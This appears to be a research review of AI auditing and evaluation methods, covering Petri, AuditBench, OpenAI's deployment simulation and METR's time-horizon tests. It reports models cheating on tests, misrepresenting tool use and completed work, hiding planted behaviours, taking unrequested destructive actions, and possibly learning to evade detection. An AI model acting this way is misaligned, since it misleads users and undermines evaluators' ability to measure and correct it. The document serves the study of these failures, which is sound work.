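| Opening words that the target's reply must start with, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a Petri run with default seeds | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

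Most of the improvement came from the helper model. When the investigator had the first three techniques but had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone. The investigator never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty adjustment made results worse because the adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads. Other tools that examine the target's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting techniques.

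Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Using text continuation and a helper, the investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, under either concealment method. It did much worse on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, averaging 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

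The high figures for document-trained models are probably due in part to how the behaviour was planted. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce something similar when it continues raw text, and developers don't normally train their models on such documents. The lower figures may be a better guide to real audits, although Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type of training best approximates future models. The scoring was also generous, because the investigator wasn't penalised for getting nine of ten guesses wrong, whereas in a real audit somebody would have to follow up all ten.

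### What else changes the result

An audit's findings depend partly on its seeds. AuditBench tests this directly in one configuration, where the investigator received the 50 most striking transcripts from a Petri run on 106 default seeds. In 41 of 64 runs, it identified a model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as those that didn't. Half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries hardly ever raised.

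Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the default seeds, which focus on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many involving chances for serious sabotage. For the same reason, Petri's scores don't measure how common a behaviour is. Anthropic says the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly draw out the behaviour, a largely arbitrary number, and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

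Even comparisons need care, because small changes to the auditor's instructions can have large effects. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which they defined as using a forbidden workaround to "complete" an impossible task. They paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some audits, the auditor received only the standard instructions, while in others it also received a real codebase for inspiration or records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. They ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of models and conditions.

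With the codebase, average scores for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, on Petri's scale of 1 to 10. In the other two pairs, scores were already near the bottom of the scale. With the benchmark records, scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The target models were the same throughout, so a developer who improved the auditor's instructions between two releases could report a large change in reward hacking when the model hadn't changed.

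Slater and colleagues had expected the records to help by showing the auditor which situations had led the target to cheat before. But when they gave the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, they got most of the same increase. The auditor had apparently benefited mainly from a clear explanation of what it was looking for. The increase did not appear when they framed reward hacking differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Anyone using Petri for measurement should probably run small pilots with several versions of the instructions before relying on the results.

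Judges add errors of their own. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models, whose agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the behaviour. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since three models can make the same mistake. Slater and colleagues replaced their first choice of judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. In one run the auditor wrote its commands as plain text, so no audit took place, and the judges gave the empty transcript the lowest possible score for bad behaviour, which someone who looked only at the averages would have counted as good conduct.

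It is also unclear how well results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. But they may also be harder to find when the model is trained not to confess them, as the AuditBench models were. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to hide its sycophancy.

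Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a method on both sorts. They train the target on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training adjust only a small random fraction of the parameters that it could otherwise change. Their hypothesis is that a model which already has the behaviour somewhere will pick it up under this handicap, while other models will struggle. They measure this with a ratio:

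R = (behaviour score after training a fraction *p* of the parameters) ÷ (score after training all of them)

One natural case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A large automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which matches the search results.

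This method could help find behaviours with hidden triggers that benchmarks miss, because the auditor doesn't need to know what sets the behaviour off. In a preliminary experiment, limited training separated five models with hidden behaviours from harmless controls, which ten standard attacks had failed to do. But somebody still has to suspect the behaviour to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

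### Have audits found behaviour that nobody had named?

Most of Petri's findings so far are behaviours that someone had already named. The seeds for the first run covered deception, sycophancy, self-preservation, power-seeking and other familiar worries. When a model deceives a user in a scenario written to tempt it into deception, the auditor may have found new circumstances in which the model deceives, but it has not found an unlisted behaviour.

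Anthropic noticed the whistleblowing while running a varied set of seeds, but it had already described the same scenario in the safety document for Claude 4, so the result is less surprising than it first appears. The attempts to report clean water and sugar are better candidates for an unexpected finding, because few people would have predicted this known behaviour in that situation. Still, the researchers had at least considered the possibility, since they deliberately made the wrongdoing harmless to see what would happen.

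Exploration played a larger part in a finding about xAI's Grok 4, which scored unusually high for deceiving users in the January 2026 run. The researchers used the scores on Petri's listed dimensions to choose which transcripts to read, and found that Grok 4 would often take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent what it had done when questioned. Petri scored unprompted initiative and deception separately, so the scores alone would not have shown that the two went together. The sequence resembles the Replit incident, in which an agent deleted a database and then gave its user false information about recovering it.

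AuditBench provides the cleanest test, because nobody told the investigator which behaviour to look for. The investigator still succeeded in about a third of runs using only chat. It was most reliable at finding behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. But it knew there was something to find, which makes the task easier than auditing a new model that may have no serious fault.

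AuditBench included a target trained to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators who read them mistook it for sycophancy, a category they already knew, and missed the planted behaviour.

These cases suggest that automated audits are good at finding known kinds of misbehaviour in situations that no one had written out in full. There is much less evidence that they find new kinds without human help, and their scores are unsuitable for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Two simple changes might improve the odds of finding something new. Some seeds could describe only a situation, such as a long and tedious job with a confusing instruction in the middle, and leave out what might go wrong. Researchers could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge rated as unproblematic,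 because reading only the ones it flagged means relying on it to detect problems that its 38 dimensions may not cover.

### What people add

People bring knowledge of the setting where a reply will be used. Park and colleagues mention mushroom-foraging books on Amazon, possibly written by AI, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which experts consider life-threatening. A forager would spot the danger immediately, but a tester working through a list of weapons, drugs and malware would have no reason to ask about mushrooms.

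People and automated tools can also work together. Park and colleagues had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual testers tried a wider range of approaches.

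The AI's suggestions gave testers new ideas but could also narrow what they tried next, and testers often accepted its verdicts and draft reports with little change. A human name on an audit report is therefore weak evidence that a person judged independently. It may be better to have people record their own verdict before they see the model's.

Choosing what to test also takes judgement, and models still seem worse at this than experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. This is only indirect evidence, because a research proposal isn't a test scenario.

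METR has had models design new AI evaluations for its researchers to score. The task was part of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update on how well models do work relevant to AI research. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

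In the same report, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the bar marks competent work, and METR's staff would only spend time on designs that were better than that. The trend is also hard to project because METR had only a few tasks of this kind, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out.

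METR's result is evidence against letting models choose the seeds on their own, but not against tools like Petri as people now use them. With Petri, a person writes the seed, a paragraph that the auditor turns into a conversation, and a person reads the outcome. Models could soon become good enough to choose seeds if the ratings keep rising as they did over the past year. A laboratory could test this by mixing model-written seeds with human-written ones and having its researchers score the findings without knowing which seeds produced them.

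## What does replaying real conversations reveal before release?

To estimate how often a model will misbehave after release, a developer needs a sample of situations like those the model will meet, in roughly the same proportions. Red-teaming and automated audits do not provide this estimate. OpenAI takes its sample from past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model continue them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

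### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

OpenAI also runs a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 broke the company's harassment policy on 21% of the relevant prompts, according to Williams and colleagues. In ordinary use it did so in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.06%. The 21% is useful for judging how the model handles difficult or hostile conversations, while the 0.06% helps estimate how many people will see a harassing reply. Neither figure can be calculated from the other without knowing how common the difficult conversations are.

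A new model can also improve by very different amounts on the two measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from very hard hacking exercises, in which the model has to extract a secret string from a target. OpenAI planted a second string in the test infrastructure, which the model should have left alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about 53% less often with Astra than with Sol.

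### The five steps

In the description by Williams and colleagues, X is the new model and Y is a model already in use.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
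4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and measure how often each one occurs.
5. If the developer releases X, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with X and compare the results with their forecasts.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a cover letter, received a draft and then asked for a shorter one. The replay keeps both requests and the old model's draft, removes the old model's shorter letter, and has the new model write one instead.

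For a behaviour *c*, the simulated rate, r_c(X→Y), is the share of replies showing *c* when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y. The realised rate, r_c(X), is the share showing *c* once people are using X. The researchers use the simulated rate directly as their forecast of the realised rate. For example, they measured r_c(5.4→5.2) to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2.

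A developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations, without writing a separate set of questions for each failure. The prefixes also look natural, and GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones. Each replay covers only one reply, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates.

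### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover only some of the ways people use OpenAI's models.

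A GPT-5 model graded the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the tested model's conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered new predictions on 20 April. Although the new predictions came after release, nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. The researchers later found and corrected two errors that had made their method look better than it was, including a wrong figure for GPT-5.2.

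The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

These 13 cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the benchmark's six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the benchmark could not show any change. Without extremism, deployment simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7 of 10. Including the smaller changes also narrows the gap, to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Deployment simulation still looks better, but the headline figures overstate how certain the difference is.

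The researchers also compared forecast and actual rates for all 20 categories across the three releases, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Common misbehaviours tend to stay common from one model to the next, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

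The researchers had expected to beat this "no change" forecast, and they did not. They scored each forecast *p* with the formula

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where N is the number of real replies examined and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Deployment simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

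| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
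| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The simulation's forecast for tool results was very good, whereas a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase in a serious form of deception. But the simulation's large errors on false information and the browser tool at least cancelled out that advantage.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than a "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change. For now, it is probably best to treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate before release, and a small one as little more accurate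 than assuming the old model's rate will continue.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search, a behaviour OpenAI had not seen in GPT-5. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. It could mislead users even when the arithmetic is right, because they may trust an answer more if they think the model looked something up.

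When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it was not tracking calculator hacking, in which the model makes a real call to the browser but only uses it to do a sum. Someone writing tests for deception might well think of invented search results, but would be less likely to think of this. A maths benchmark would probably have marked the answers correct. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

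Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have exposed the habit before release. GPT-5 hadn't behaved this way in the original conversations, but GPT-5.1 did when answering the same users. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal a kind of failure nobody had listed. But it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about when the researchers ran the audit. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no other new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 0.003%.

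After identifying calculator hacking, OpenAI could track it as an expected behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes it among the deceptive behaviours that the company checked by replay before release. The revised forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

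In July 2026, OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had badly underestimated this behaviour before, though OpenAI had since changed it considerably, so the error may not recur.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between the old model and the new one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The overall error then splits into two factors:

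r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and the simulated environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same model's users and only the environment differs. If one factor is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the worst errors should be easier to reduce than if users' habits had caused them.

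But conversations change over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during those weeks, which makes the cause hard to determine. Still, the researchers think they might have done better using only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a long period.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and looked at the difference between the two sets of results, so that flaws affecting both simulations equally would cancel. OpenAI predicted that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It used a 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories, so some of the changes it reported may be due to chance.

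OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. This is a weakness in a method whose main attraction is that people can compare its forecasts with what happened. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future. One way would be to keep each version of the grading software running until after the release it was used to predict.

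### Simulating tools for agents

Recreating a coding agent's environment is much harder. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls, which depend on files, accounts and network services that have since changed. Rebuilding them exactly may be impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model, GPT-5.4, to stand in for the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the output. Petri's auditor also makes up tool results, but the simulator had four sources of information to keep it realistic:

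- It could see the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command, including failures such as a lost connection.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands there if they didn't need anything from outside.
- It could search a database of past commands and their real outputs.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

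The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To test realism, they showed a judge model the start of a session and two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of the four extra sources of information and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it was guessing.

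The judge also ran on GPT-5.4, so it may have overlooked the same oddities as the simulator. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, Sol chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. Looking real to a judge probably matters less than matching real rates of misbehaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions produced rates close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars.

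OpenAI's simulation showed that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI therefore had a useful warning of the general problem before it had to explain why the model had deleted users' files. But a higher rate of overreach in its employees' coding sessions would not have revealed the specific mistake that caused those deletions.

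### Public conversations for outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

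The rates estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. This is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a modest change between releases.

WildChat can also reveal habits specific to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat prefixes and in real use. An outside researcher with suitable access to the model might therefore have found this behaviour using conversations more than a year old.

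The collection is much less useful for evaluating agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agentic work, such as false claims about tools or completed tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, though the difference could be due to chance.

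Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the ranking based on these flags was almost identical to the Petri ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Short, ordinary chats and invented high-stakes scenarios give surprisingly similar results. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday replies may reflect a general tendency that also shows up in serious situations, or that Petri's overall scores may depend more on common faults, such as complying too readily, than on the rare dangers its scenarios target. They don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the exercise with o3 as judge hardly changed the models'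 order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### What replay misses

Replay is a poor way to look for very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Developers could sample more of the risky conversations and correct the estimate for the oversampling, but they would need some idea of which conversations are risky.

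Old conversations also reflect what people asked an earlier model to do. If a new model has new tools, or can work unattended for much longer, people will give it jobs that nobody gave the earlier one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not captured, and paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Replaying shorter sessions with earlier models would probably not have helped much, since few of those sessions would have involved comparable work.

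Replay is more promising for catching behaviour like GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, which appeared in ordinary conversations without a special trigger. A large replay would have produced plenty of examples, but an auditor would still have had to recognise the flattery as a fault. An automated auditor might have liked it, as many users did.

Some failures are also easier to recognise from what the user does next. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond. A user who writes back that the file is missing, or that the quotation doesn't exist, helps an auditor identify the failure. A replay ends with the new model's reply, so this evidence becomes available only when real people start using the model.

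## What do task-based tests reveal beyond the score?

Task-based tests require a model to complete a whole job. Evaluators mostly use them to measure capability and tend to report one score. Each run also leaves a transcript of how the model did the job. Some of the worst behaviour that evaluators saw in 2026 appeared in tests that were only meant to measure capability.

### How a task-based test is built

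The designer writes the instructions and prepares a container, an isolated environment with the files and programs the task needs. Agent software, often called a scaffold, connects the model to its tools. A budget of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) limits how long the model can work. When the model stops, a scorer checks the result. The scorer is usually a program but can be a person or another model.

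*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, and its set-up shows how many decisions such a test involves. Each agent gets one graphics processor, eight processor cores and a basic Python installation, to which it can add other software. A run ends after 10 hours or 5 million tokens. Output tokens count double and stored input tokens count as one-tenth, to reflect what they cost. The agent can use the internet only through a proxy that records its traffic and blocks certain sites. Because the list of blocked sites might have gaps, the researchers also had a judge model check every run for leaked answers.

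A multiple-choice question allows four or five responses, and its designer has read them all. An agent in a container can issue any command that the software accepts. Even with only 20 sensible commands at each step, there are more than 10⁶⁵ ways to carry out a 50-step job, so the designer can't have considered more than a tiny fraction of them. The agent can therefore find a good solution that the designer missed, or break a rule that nobody thought to write down.

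### What a pass or fail leaves out

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes two failures that would receive the same score. In one run, an agent directs several helper models and none of them produces a correct proof. In the other, a helper produces a correct proof, but the agent submits a flawed revision of it. The first agent needs to get better at mathematics, while the second needs to get better at choosing between drafts. A developer can tell which problem they have only by examining the intermediate work.

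Other failures come from the test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many agents on shared benchmarks, used an automated tool to check 1,634 transcripts against a rubric and found that agents often ran into bugs in the benchmark or in the agent software.

A pass can be just as misleading, since a scorer that checks only the final answer also rewards cheating. Cheating matters both for capability, because the agent may not be able to do the task, and for propensity, because the agent took a shortcut it should have avoided. METR encountered the capability problem on a large scale when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

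### METR's time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR proposed the time horizon because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

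METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function as in the Rasch model for benchmark questions, with human time replacing question difficulty.

Suppose *h* is 120 minutes and β is 1. On a two-hour task, the expression inside σ is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. Halving the task's length adds 1 to that expression, so the chance rises to 73% for a one-hour task and 88% for a half-hour task. Doubling the length subtracts 1, so the chance falls to 27% for a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 46 minutes, so a developer who needs a reliable agent needs to use a much shorter horizon than the one in the headlines.

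METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repairs.

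A horizon also averages over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show what the tasks it always failed have in common, which someone looking for unexpected behaviour would want to know.

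### Where the time horizon stands now

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal's summary of a report by The Information. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

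METR needed new tasks to measure this. It had already enlarged its collection by about a third in January 2026, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, Newsroom America reports.

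Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. For example, they fell short of people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this kind of weakness to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

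Task-based tests have a similar bias, since a task is much easier to include if a program can score it. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, and found in other research that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on how OpenAI's and Google's models perform on work inside those companies to calculate that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The METR-style estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But a gap this large suggests that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a model can take over a week of someone's ordinary work.

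The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### How cheating spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

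In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using a version of its task collection with over a hundred software tasks. OpenAI provided the model, a version without its usual safeguards, and access to its unedited reasoning.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. On one task, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

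METR's normal rule is to count such runs as failures. It also tried two other rules, with very different results.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, and succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs. METR had few long tasks, and these have the most influence on a long time-horizon estimate.

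None of the three rules for scoring runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting such a run as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

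The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take well over a year to cover at the current doubling time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. METR does not regard any of the estimates as robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

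METR knew that models cheat, and had a definition of cheating and a rule for scoring it ready. It had not prepared for cheating so frequent that the measured time horizon depended on that rule, which made the measurement unreliable. If METR had only looked at which runs passed, it would have missed the problem and reported a horizon of over 270 hours.

Models other than Sol also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked, so asking a model at the end whether it cheated can't replace checking the transcripts.

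METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents inside the company. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But it could become more worried if a future model cheated much less, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR suggests that outsiders can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a fall in detected cheating reflects better behaviour or better concealment, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

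OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of this review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Budgets and agent software

METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. More generally, the result of a task-based test depends on the model, scaffold and budget together, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model.

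In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, models consistently did better with scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) designed for a particular benchmark than with general-purpose ones. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested five models and seven scaffolds on a single software task. Both the cost and the share of completed runs varied with the scaffold, which affected cost more than the type of connection between the model and its tools did. Because the study used only one task, it can't show how large these differences usually are.

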